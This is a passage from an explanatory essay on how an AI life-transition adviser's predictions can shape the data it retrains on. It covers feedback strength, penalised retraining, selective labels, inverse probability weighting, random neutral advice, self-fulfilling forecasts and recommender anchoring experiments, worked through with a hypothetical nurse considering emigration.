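| 9 | 5 | −5 |

The tipping point is −1, since 0.2 + 1.2 × (−1) = −1. Each round multiplies the distance from −1 by 1.2, so predictions above −1 rise and those below it fall. Wages and winters in Toronto are the same in both columns. The 1954 theorem still holds, because reports capped at the ends of the scale change continuously with the prediction. The line now meets the diagonal, where reports match predictions, at −5, −1 and 5, but retraining reaches −1 only if the first version predicts exactly −1.

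Hardt argues that strong feedback is common on online platforms, where a model's influence on the data is often too large to treat as a small error. Nobody knows b for emigration. A value above 1 seems unlikely for ratings, because a nurse's rating would then depend more on what she read than on anything that happened to her. It is easier to imagine for uptake. If a career adviser predicts how many people will enter an occupation, and people read a high number as a sign of good prospects, a small rise in the prediction could cause a larger rise in entrants.

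### What a penalty on large predictions costs

Hardt's remedy for strong feedback is to penalise large predictions. Statisticians call this regularization and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it limits the model's influence on its own data. The developer adds δ × prediction² to the squared error, where δ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update then becomes:

next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

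Retraining converges as long as b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the adviser that started at 1 moves to 0.93 and then 0.88. The one that started at −2 moves to −1.47 and then −1.04. Both converge to 0.2/(1.5 − 1.2), or about 0.67, so the first error doesn't affect the final value.

The penalty makes the adviser's predictions wrong, and more data will not correct them. Nurses who read a prediction of 0.67 report 1 on average. In the milder case, with s = 4 and b = 0.4, the same penalty lowers the prediction from 6.67 to 3.64, but nurses who read 3.64 go on to report 5.45 on average, a serious error for someone deciding whether to move. The penalty pulls predictions towards zero, which on a ten-point scale is the worst possible life. A developer could pull them towards 5 instead, which would give a prediction of 5.91 and an average report of 6.36. But 5 would then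 be the adviser's default prediction for every move, and someone would have to justify that choice.

Someone who knows b can undo the shrinkage by multiplying the penalised prediction by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b). In the mild case this turns 3.64 back into 6.67. In the strong case it gives −1, the tipping point. A forecast of −1 would come true if the adviser published it, but if the developer then retrained without the penalty, even a tiny error would push the predictions to one end of the scale.

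Hardt concludes that retraining with a penalty preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. If s is 4 for Toronto and 3 for Dublin, and b is 0.4 for both, the penalised predictions are 3.64 and 2.73. Ana would learn that Toronto suits nurses like her better than Dublin does, but not how satisfied she would be in either place. For cases where people see only the ranking, Hardt suggests rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. This recovers the correct order however strong the positive feedback is, provided that b is the same for every alternative. Rescaling suits a recommender that lists occupations better than an adviser that tells Ana to expect a satisfaction score of 7.

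### How well the model fits a life transition

Hardt illustrates retraining with a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. Life transitions differ from video watching in several ways that affect whether a developer can use the model.

#### Few rounds

With b = 0.4, the adviser that starts at 8 comes within 0.1 of its stable point after three retrainings, or nine years if reports arrive three years after the advice. With b = 0.9 and the same starting gap, it would take 25 retrainings, or 75 years. Retraining every month wouldn't speed this up, because a nurse who reads a prediction today can't report the result for three years. In the strong-feedback example, the optimistic adviser takes 21 years to reach the top of the scale. For most advisers, then, the first two or three versions matter far more than the stable point, so an auditor should check which way the predictions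 are moving and how fast.

#### People who respond differently

Expectations probably matter more to some nurses than to others. Suppose newly qualified nurses have s = 2.8 and b = 0.6, while experienced nurses have s = 5.4 and b = 0.1. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are 7 and 6. With δ = 0.5 they are 3.1 and 3.9, so the order reverses. An employment service that offered relocation grants to the people with the highest predictions would choose the newly qualified nurses without the penalty and the experienced nurses with it. Hardt notes that when b varies, the stable predictions need not keep the order of the model-independent parts. The three-version estimate still works if the developer applies it to each group separately, but it is noisier because each group has fewer reports.

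#### Who goes

Hardt's result holds however much the adviser changes the mix of people who move, provided two conditions are met. The first is that every kind of person keeps appearing in the data, which fails if the adviser puts a whole group off moving. The second is that s and b stay the same for people with the same recorded features, which fails if encouragement draws in less keen nurses and nobody recorded how keen they were. An estimate of b from successive versions of the adviser then mixes a prediction's effect on each person with its effect on who moves.

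#### Changes that look like feedback

Reports can also change for reasons unrelated to the adviser, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an ageing population as an example. Suppose b is 0, so predictions have no effect on ratings, but rents in Toronto rise. Nurses who read the first prediction of 8 report 7.2, and the next group reports 6.88. The three versions are the same as in the earlier example, so the calculation again gives b = 0.4, wrongly this time. Hardt acknowledges that the estimate fails if s or b drifts over time. Showing different predictions to two comparable groups in the same year would help, because the rise in rents would affect both.

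*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models feedback and outside change together. In each round, a share α of the data comes from a source that the adviser doesn't affect, and the rest responds to the model. The unaffected share makes retraining more stable, because ε now only has to be below γ/((1 − α)β). If b is 1.2 among nurses who used the adviser, but 40% of the reports come from nurses who never saw a prediction, the effective b in the combined data is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, and retraining converges. It stops converging once more than five-sixths of the reports come from users. An adviser could therefore be stable at launch and become unstable as more people use it. This assumes that the advice doesn't affect non-users indirectly, for example through rents.

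Lee and Zrnic also show that the adviser's total extra loss over time is limited by how far the stable point moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works when society changes slowly but can fail when it changes fast and unpredictably. Suppose s falls by 0.1 in each round and b is 0.4. The stable point then falls by about 0.17 per round, and in the long run every version predicts about 0.17 more than its users report. That error is small, but the developer would see it in every round and might wrongly attribute it to the adviser's influence on its users.

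### When people's responses jump

The older convergence results assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. This is probably reasonable when thousands of nurses each have their own threshold for leaving, because a slightly higher prediction persuades only a few more of them. It isn't reasonable when an institution applies one cut-off to everybody. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. Students just below it are markedly more likely to graduate than students just above it. If an employment service paid for retraining only when an adviser predicted a rating of at least 6, a change from 5.9 to 6.1 could decide whether someone changed career.

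Loss of trust can also cause a jump. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, the blogger Jessica points out that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions if its new predictions clash with what users expect, because they may stop trusting it and decide everything themselves. Ana might stop using an adviser that told her 7 in March and 5 in April, even if the developer had made only a minor update.

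Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. That is doubtful for an adviser with a reputation, because nurses in Porto will have heard how things went for colleagues who followed its earlier advice.

Outside the older conditions, a single stable model may not exist. Even when one does, it can be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard, in general, as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for that problem. This difficulty applies to models with many settings. If an adviser follows Hardt's two-number formula, the developer can solve for the stable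 point directly.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by having the developer keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each user. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. The proof relies on *no-regret* methods, whose average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer trains with any such method, the mixture of versions becomes stable however people respond to predictions, even if their responses depend on every earlier version.

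Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex. In the crowded-career example, retraining on only the latest round produced forecasts that alternated between 1 and 0 indefinitely. If the developer trains on every round so far, the forecasts approach 0.5 and the mixture becomes stable. But the career is still either empty or full each year, so a forecast of 0.5 is always off by 0.5. Once the mixture is stable, the developer has no reason to retrain, but that doesn't make the forecast useful to someone choosing a career.

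The guarantee is also weak after only a few rounds. If ratings are rescaled to a 0–1 range, squared error cannot exceed 1. Farina and Perdomo's formula for strongly convex losses then guarantees only that the mixture is at most 0.70 worse than the best single model after three rounds, and at most 0.33 worse after ten. Ten rounds would take an emigration adviser about 30 years.

In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) treat the number of releases as the main constraint. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture in roughly d × log(1/tolerance) releases, where d is the number of settings in the model and the tolerance is how far from stable the mixture may be. They also prove that, when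 the tolerance is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. With ten settings and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 releases before constants and smaller factors. At three years each, these would take almost 140 years. Hardt's formula needs only two retrainings because it assumes that people's responses follow a straight line. A developer of an emigration adviser will have to make and test some such assumption, since there won't be enough releases to do without one.

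A mixture could also give Ana and a colleague with an identical record different versions of the model on the same day, one predicting 7 and the other 5, and each would act on her own number. The second paper shows that when responses are smooth and εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can avoid this by averaging the settings of all the models in the mixture, which produces a single model that is itself stable.

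These results do not show that a stable adviser is a good one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Farina and Perdomo note that when each model is scored on the data its own use produces, a stable model has, in the worst cases, the highest loss of all. A stable model can also be perfectly accurate and still do harm. In the strong-feedback example, the pessimistic adviser ends up predicting −5, the nurses who move report −5, and the developer sees no error to correct.

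## Learning about people who were advised against the transition

An AI adviser can keep wrongly discouraging people from a transition even when its predictions have no effect on how anyone's life turns out. If it wrongly encourages a nurse to move to Toronto, the developer receives her disappointing rating three years later and the next prediction falls, so this kind of mistake tends to correct itself. If it wrongly discourages her, her rating is a missing outcome, and the developer never gets the evidence that would expose the mistake.

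### Outcomes that nobody records

Bail decisions leave a similar gap. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe such data as selectively labelled, because earlier decisions determine which labels, or recorded outcomes, a model can learn from. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that the model then estimates how released defendants behave, while the court wants to know about all defendants. The emigration adviser's prediction is narrower than Ana's question in the same way.

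*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes missing labels that exist but are hidden from those that never come into existence. If a patient was never tested for a disease, a later test could show whether they have it. But Ana never lived in Toronto, so the developer cannot collect her rating of life there.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by which part of the process a decision affects. Two of them change who appears in the data. In a sampling loop, decisions change who comes forward next. For example, people whose accents a voice assistant handles badly may stop using it, and the developer then collects less of their speech. In a machine-learning model loop, decisions change whose outcomes enter the training data, as when a lender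 learns about repayment only from people who received loans. An AI emigration adviser could create both. Older nurses might stop asking if they hear that it always advises against going, and those who ask and then stay at home produce no ratings.

Pagan and colleagues simulated a sampling loop on a platform with 1,000 users, 504 of them from a group that was less interested in a particular item on average. Users left if the platform did not recommend the item to them, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps the less interested group had shrunk to 89 users, and it stayed near that size. Real people rarely leave after one disappointment, so the simulation is weak evidence of how fast this would happen in practice. But it shows that most of a group can disappear from the data without anyone intending to exclude it.

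A developer can tell the two loops apart by comparing the usage logs with the survey reports. If fewer older nurses consult the adviser each year, the logs will show the decline. If they still ask but hardly any of them move, the logs will look normal and the gap will appear only in the survey reports.

### How one early error can be exposed or confirmed

Suppose that 1,000 nurses in their late forties consider emigrating each year. Without advice, 500 would go, and they would later rate their lives at 6 on average. The developer doesn't know this because it has only a small early sample from this age group, with an average rating of 4. The adviser recommends emigration only when it predicts a rating above 5, so it advises all 1,000 against going, and only 50 go.

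If those 50 are the most determined nurses, they may do unusually well and average 8. The next model then predicts 8 and recommends emigration to the whole group. Hundreds go, and their reports bring the estimate down towards 6. The developer discovers its original error after one round, but the prediction of 8 was about two points too high for the nurses who received it.

But perhaps the 50 went because circumstances pushed them, such as a lost job or a partner's transfer, and they average 4. Each year the next model predicts 4 again, the adviser advises against going, and the same thing happens. After ten years the developer has 500 reports. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, so that they typically differ from the average by about 2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.8 to 4.2. (A range calculated this way contains the true average in 95% of samples.)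 The extra data have made the developer more certain of a number that is two points too low for the group. An auditor who compared predictions with reports would find no error, because the people who went did average 4. The other 450 each year, who would have gone if the adviser had not advised against it, would have averaged about 6.2.

A misleading start like this may not be rare. If the true average is 6, an early sample of only four nurses will average below 5 about 16% of the time. An adviser that divided people into 100 groups of this kind would start by wrongly discouraging about 16 of them. It might also wrongly encourage some groups whose true average is 4, but those people would make the transition and report how it went, so the developer would discover the mistake.

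The error lasts only if the advice is extremely persuasive. In the example, it stops nine out of ten people who would have gone, whereas a conversation with a single AI-generated older self moved stated choices by about ten percentage points in the MIT trial. If the adviser deterred only one in ten, 450 nurses would still go. Even if the 50 who stayed would all have rated their lives at 10 had they gone, those 450 would average 5.6, enough to reverse the recommendation. A lasting error is more plausible when the developer divides people into very small groups, or when the prediction is also used to decide something, such as who receives a relocation grant.

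Hardt's convergence result assumes that no kind of person disappears from the data. The example meets this condition, since 50 nurses in their late forties report every year. The developer is still misled, because those 50 differ from the rest of the group in ways that nobody recorded. If no nurses in their late forties went, the model would have to extrapolate from other people to make a prediction for them.

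### Giving more weight to rare reports

The standard repair is inverse probability weighting, which counts each report in inverse proportion to the person's chance of going. Suppose the developer knows that 200 of the 1,000 nurses have a relative abroad. After reading the discouraging advice, 40 of these 200 go and average 8. Only 10 of the other 800 go, and they average 5.5. The plain average of the 50 reports is 7.5. With weighting, each nurse with a relative abroad stands for 200/40 = 5 people and each of the others for 800/10 = 80:

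weighted average = (40 × 5 × 8 + 10 × 80 × 5.5) / 1,000 = 6

This is the average to expect if all 1,000 went, but it is right only if the nurses who went are typical of others with the same recorded features. If those without relatives abroad went because they had lost their jobs, and the developer did not record job losses, weighting will not reveal the problem. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, treat this as a problem of identification, meaning that when unrecorded factors influenced who was selected, the data alone cannot determine the answer, however many reports there are.

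The method also breaks down when the probability of going is close to zero. In the example, if one of the ten nurses rated her life at 10 instead of 5, the weighted average would rise by 0.4. If only two of the 800 had gone, the same change in one rating would raise it by 2 points, and if nobody had gone, the developer would be dividing by zero. Zhou and Matsouaka (2020) explain in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* that a few very large weights can make estimates unstable and biased. Statisticians can trim the extreme weights or use alternatives that favour people who had a reasonable chance of either going or staying. These methods steady the estimate by giving less weight to people whom the adviser nearly always deters, but those are the people the developer needs to learn about.

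De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that it is rarely reasonable to assume that everyone had some chance of being observed. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. When the rules prevent a whole group from being released, reweighting the data on other defendants cannot show what would have happened if that group had been released.

Pooling reports from every earlier version of the adviser can help. If nurses in their late forties had a 50% chance of moving abroad under the first version and a 1% chance under the current one, their chance of appearing in the pooled data is 1 − 0.5 × 0.99, or 50.5%. Weighting each report by the inverse of this chance gives it a weight of about 2, compared with 100 under the current version alone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses this calculation to steady its estimates. A developer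 should therefore keep the reports of people who moved before the adviser launched, although they become less useful as conditions abroad change.

Data from earlier versions of the AI are much less useful if every version discouraged the same people. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, simulated a lender that accepted only applicants above a cut-off. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as one that learned only from the latest accepted applicants. They also proved that retraining only on accepted people can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even when the predictions do not influence anyone.

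### Giving a range, or filling in the gaps

The developer can calculate the range of possible averages instead of a single estimate. In the example, 50 nurses report an average of 4 and 450 would-be movers report nothing. If all 450 would have rated their lives at 0, the average for the 500 would be 0.4, and if they would all have said 10, it would be 9.4. Without further assumptions, the developer can't tell whether the average for emigration is above or below the adviser's cut-off of 5.

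Valdrighi and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that similar people have similar outcomes. Suppose nurses in their early forties emigrate and average 6.5. If the average can change by at most 0.2 for each year of age, nurses five years older would average between 5.5 and 7.5, and the adviser should not have discouraged them. If it can change by 0.4 a year, the range is 4.5 to 8.5, which is too wide to show whether the advice was wrong.

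The result depends on that limit, which the developer cannot learn from accepted people alone. In the lending simulation, which covered 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants, the researchers mostly assumed they knew the limit. The range for a rejected applicant's chance of repaying started at 0 to 1 and soon narrowed to a width of about 0.1. The resulting model stayed closer to one trained with every outcome known than any rival method did. Setting the limit 50% too high moved the model further away. Setting the limit 50% too low happened to bring the model closer, but the guarantee no longer holds because the true value can then fall outside the range. When the researchers estimated the limit from data, they used a small set of applicants accepted at random.

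Other methods fill in the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts nearly always reach the same decision, a developer can treat their judgment as the true outcome. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The method made little difference in the real data because few calls were near-certain rejections. When the researchers partly simulated the outcomes, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on calls that workers would confidently have screened out. They could detect this only when the test data also included the filled-in cases.

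This remedy would make matters worse for the emigration adviser. When many call workers agree, they may share real expertise, although De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that they may also share a misconception. The nurses all decided to stay at home because one adviser told them the same thing, so using their decisions as evidence would mean treating the estimate of 4 as a fact.

Errors in the filled-in values distort the group's average more when more ratings are missing. If 95% of the ratings are missing and the developer fills them in 2 points too low, the average comes out 1.9 points too low. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) reports that every method of filling in missing bail outcomes relies on assumptions nobody can verify, and that the choice of method consistently changes how the resulting model behaves.

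### Neutral advice for a random few

The developer could instead collect some of the missing reports. Each year the adviser could give 50 of the 1,000 nurses, chosen at random, neutral advice, meaning information about emigrating without a prediction or a recommendation. About 25 of them would go, as they would have done without an adviser. With a standard deviation of 2, the average of 25 reports has a standard error of 2/√25 = 0.4, and the 95% interval is:

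6 ± 1.96 × 0.4 = about 5.2 to 6.8

That is enough to overturn the estimate of 4. If the true average is 6, the 25 reports will average more than 5 over 99% of the time, and so reverse the recommendation. If it is 4, they will wrongly reverse the recommendation less than 1% of the time.

These figures assume that all 25 nurses answer the survey. If a third drop out, the interval widens to about 5.0 to 7.0. Worse, the nurses who drop out may be those who were unhappy and came home, which would make emigration look better than it was. The developer should therefore follow nurses who return as carefully as those who stay abroad. The neutral group's results also cover only people who chose to go without a recommendation. If the adviser then urged everyone to go, some less keen nurses would go too, and they might do worse.

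Even when random neutral advice works, about 22 more nurses would emigrate each year than if all 50 had read the discouraging advice, and many of them would regret it if the estimate of 4 is right. If the estimate is wrong, the adviser is needlessly stopping about 430 nurses a year, or nearly 1,300 by the time the first neutral group has been abroad for three years. The developer could shorten this wait by collecting reports from nurses who emigrated without consulting the adviser, if those nurses resemble the ones who consult it. Neutral advice has no effect on people who have stopped asking, so it does not correct a sampling loop.

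### What studies of lending and bail found

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that needs at least 70% of its loans repaid. The bank knows each applicant's credit score, from 300 to 820, but not how scores relate to repayment. It lends to everyone above an initial cut-off, learns from their repayments and then sets a new rule. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the new rule was essentially useless, however much data the bank had collected. With a lower first cut-off, the new rule could be close to the best possible.

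Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that a bank that is too strict will stay that way if its learning method changes the rule only after an error and it makes no errors on the people it accepts. The emigration adviser that predicts 4 and receives reports averaging 4 is stuck in much the same way. The bank can escape by giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan, however small, and reweighting the results. It doesn't need a lottery, since approving every hundredth applicant below the cut-off would also work. They also tested a rule that accepts everyone above the cut-off and gives those below it a chance that shrinks as their prospects worsen. For an adviser, this would mean offering neutral advice most often to people just below the cut-off of 5.

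For a test closer to bail, Kilbertus and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of parole decisions using records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. Strict cut-offs did slightly better at first, but the exploring rules soon overtook them. After about 100 rounds, the exploring rules were ahead even when their early mistakes were counted, and they had smaller gaps between the release rates of white and other offenders. Earlier release decisions had probably already shaped the records, and Kilbertus and colleagues say that only using the method in practice would show how well it works on the real population. For an emigration adviser, 100 rounds would take 300 years, although its developer would be trying to correct one estimate, which takes far fewer reports than learning a whole rule.

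Evidence from lending supports a more limited use of random data. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested credit-scoring methods on data from a randomised trial that represented the full population of borrowers. Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants improved the scoring only modestly, and correcting how lenders evaluate their models was much more promising. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reviews other credit studies, which found that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a model's accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies. For an emigration adviser, this suggests using the 25 neutral reports first to check its predictions. They are too few to train a detailed model, but enough to show that a prediction of 4 is wrong.

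Researchers can learn from court decisions without adding any randomness, because judges differ in how readily they release people. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges. The researchers remove those a model rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compare the share of the remaining defendants who fail to return to court with the share among those the stricter judge released. This works if the judges receive similar cases. An employment service whose human counsellors differ in how strongly they encourage emigration could use a similar method, as long as clients do not choose their counsellor. These differences would disappear if everyone used the same adviser.

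### Whether to explore when the stakes are a life

Kilbertus and colleagues reject fully random decisions in criminal justice, since defendants would be released by coin flip, and say that even limited randomness there needs a wider ethical discussion. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) warns that people approved at random for a job, a loan or a medical test may suffer insecure work, poor credit or unnecessary procedures. It proposes combining exploration with recourse, which lets people change a decision by changing something about their situation. An AI adviser could offer recourse by telling a nurse which change, such as passing a language exam, would alter its prediction.

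Neutral advice is less intrusive than a random loan or release, because each nurse still decides for herself. The objection is that she asked for the adviser's best estimate and the developer withheld it to collect data. That objection seems decisive if the estimate rests on thousands of reports or warns of a serious danger. It is much weaker when the estimate rests on four people, because the developer then knows too little to make a firm recommendation. With a standard deviation of 2, four reports averaging 4 give a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 6. A developer could show everyone that range instead of making a recommendation for the group, which would probably put off fewer nurses and withhold nothing. But the nurses who went would still have seen a discouraging number first, so their average could differ from that of a group given neutral advice.

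If the developer uses a random group, it should tell people before they ask for advice and give the estimate to anyone who wants it. Nurses who go ahead after getting neutral advice take a risk that mostly benefits those who ask three years later. Some nurses would accept this if someone explained it, but no study has yet asked people facing a life transition whether they would.

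## Telling an accurate prediction from a self-fulfilling one

If Ana reads a prediction of 7 and later rates her life in Toronto at 7, the prediction may reflect a real pattern among nurses like her. Or reading the 7 may have influenced her rating, and she would have reported a 6 if she had read a 5. The developer's records look the same in both cases. Giving neutral advice to a few randomly chosen people doesn't show which explanation is right, because an encouraging number changes who moves as well as how they fare.

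### How "you will be glad you did it" can come true

Expectation can affect experience. Having read a 7, Ana can treat her lonely first winter as a phase, while a colleague who read a 5 takes the same winter as proof that the adviser was right. Expectation can also shape how Ana understands the change in herself. When she notices that she phones home less often, she already has an explanation from the adviser.

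By then she has also sold her car, spent her savings and left her parents, and it would hurt to conclude that she did so for nothing. Psychologists have long argued that people come to value what they have sacrificed a lot for. An encouraging forecast makes it easier for her to believe the move was worthwhile. A nurse who moved despite a discouraging forecast has a ready reason to admit the mistake and go home.

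Other people can make a forecast come true even if Ana forgets it. Her mother sees the 7 and lends her the deposit on a flat, her partner agrees to come, and the hospital nominates her for a relocation grant. If the score were 5, they might urge caution and keep their money, and she would move alone into a rented room. Medical Brief described a similar hypothetical case, in which a hospital uses an algorithm to reserve intensive rehabilitation for patients likely to recover well. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and less encouragement, so they recover more slowly.

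*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on this last route. In the 1960s Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told their teachers that it could identify pupils who were about to "bloom". The researchers had chosen the pupils they named, about 20% of the children, at random. Eight months later those pupils had gained significantly more IQ points than the others. Apparently nobody told the children or their parents about the forecast, so its effect must have come through the teachers. Later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects.

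Each route can also have the opposite effect. For example, a high forecast could leave Ana disappointed, or a low one could prompt her to find friends and a flat before she arrives. Nobody has measured any of these routes for a life transition, so even the sign of b is uncertain.

### Why a good track record is weak evidence

People normally discover that a forecasting method is faulty when its forecasts turn out false. King and Mertens argue that a self-fulfilling forecast comes true even if the method is faulty, so nobody looks for the fault.

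Their example is a police force whose crime-forecasting software develops a bug that makes its daily list of hotspots essentially random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the listed areas, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem to come true. Captain Rotation uses the list only to divide the difficult patrols among her officers, without changing how many go to each area, and after a month she can see that the forecasts are useless. A developer who checks the adviser's predictions against ratings from people who have read them is in Captain Deployment's position, however careful the check. If the developer then retrains on those ratings as if they were independent facts about Toronto, the fault passes into the next version.

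How much this should worry a developer depends on b. Suppose nurses who read no prediction average 6, and the adviser wrongly predicts 8. If b is 0.4, the nurses who read the prediction average 6.8, and the developer sees an error of 1.2 instead of 2. If b is 0.9, they average 7.8, and the error of 0.2 is hard to tell from chance in 100 reports, because their average is typically off by about that much. The error disappears completely only when b is 1. King and Mertens say that Captain Deployment may get a much weaker error signal instead of none.

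Comparing outcomes can also expose a self-fulfilling prediction that looks accurate. If the two captains compared their records, they would see that the same list had come true in one precinct and failed in the other. Rosenthal and Jacobson could detect the effect of the teachers' expectations because they had chosen the names at random and retested every child. King and Mertens accept that a controlled study can expose a self-fulfilling prophecy, but point out that people often need forecasts before anyone has time to run one. This objection matters less for emigration, because the developer has to wait three years for ratings anyway. The problem is more serious where a comparison would be unethical. Doctors who expect a comatose patient to do badly may withdraw life support, and after the patient dies nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

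### Better predictions and worse outcomes

A model can rank people more accurately because its use has harmed some of them, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with better forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, and the survival gap between the two groups widens.

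The same thing could happen to Ana's colleagues. Suppose a Toronto hospital gives every new nurse a mentor. Nurses with relatives in the city average 7.5 with or without one. Nurses without relatives there average 6.5 with a mentor and would average 5 without. An adviser trained on their reports predicts 7.5 for nurses with relatives in the city and 6.5 for the others. The hospital then runs short of mentors and reserves them for nurses with predictions above 7.

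| Nurses | First prediction | Average before | Average after | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With relatives in Toronto | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Without relatives in Toronto | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |

Whether this harm shows up depends on the measure of accuracy. *Discrimination*, how well a model ranks people, looks better because the gap between the groups has grown from 1 point to 2.5. *Calibration*, whether the predictions are right on average, reveals the problem at first, because nurses who were shown a prediction of 6.5 report 5. After retraining, the model predicts 5 and the nurses report 5, so calibration no longer reveals the problem and both measures look excellent.

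Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on data from before its launch and still calibrated on data from after it, then its use either changed no treatment decisions or changed only those that made no difference to the outcome. So if an adviser's original predictions have stayed perfectly calibrated since launch, that is evidence that its advice made no difference to average ratings. A developer should therefore compare new reports with the first version's predictions as well as the latest version's.

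A gap between predictions and outcomes doesn't show whether the adviser did harm. If the hospital had begun with no mentors and then assigned them to nurses whom the adviser expected to struggle, the scores of nurses without relatives would have risen from 5 to 6.5. The adviser would then rank nurses less accurately, and its predictions for this group would be 1.5 points too low. A manager who looked only at its accuracy might cancel a mentoring scheme that worked. Higher rents could also cause a gap.

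The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment, and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The researchers used simulations, not patient data. In some simulations, the standard score for discrimination, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. The researchers recommend a trial that gives some caregivers access to the model but not others, then compares how their patients fare. For emigration, an operator could randomise which hospitals see the predictions to measure how much of the effect comes through employers' support.

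### How far a displayed rating pulls people's own

The closest measurements of b come from entertainment. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues ran experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Users who re-rated films without seeing a prediction gave much the same ratings as before. Users shown a false prediction one point above or below their earlier rating tended to move towards it. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, some users switched between liking and disliking a film. Users rating a film on the site for the first time also moved towards the displayed prediction, whether or not the researchers had skewed it, but they were less satisfied with the skewed predictions.

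Those users were remembering films, whereas *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested people who had just watched or read something. In the first experiment, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them were shown a made-up prediction, presented as coming from a recommender system, that they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. In the second, 197 people watched a show chosen by a real recommender, and the researchers raised or lowered some of the predictions by 1.5 points. In the third, 61 people rated jokes with predictions shifted by up to 1.5 points either way.

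| What people rated | People compared | Gap between displayed ratings | Gap between people's own ratings | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before viewing | 60 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after viewing | 57 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, number from a system "in its early stages" | 60 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Show chosen by a real recommender | 98 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
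| Jokes | 61 | 3 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

A number shown after the episode shifted ratings about as much as one shown before it. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number acted as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjusted too little when choosing their rating, and did not change how they experienced the episode. With about 30 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two timings.

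The number had much less effect when participants read that the system was still being tested. The researchers describe the effect as minimal or absent, though their figures are consistent with a true gap of about −0.2 to 0.7. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), also reports that perceived reliability matters. If so, b should grow with an adviser's reputation. King and Mertens describe a credibility loop, in which people's reliance on a source's forecasts makes them come true, and people then trust the source more because they did. An estimate of b from an adviser's first few versions could then be too low for later ones.

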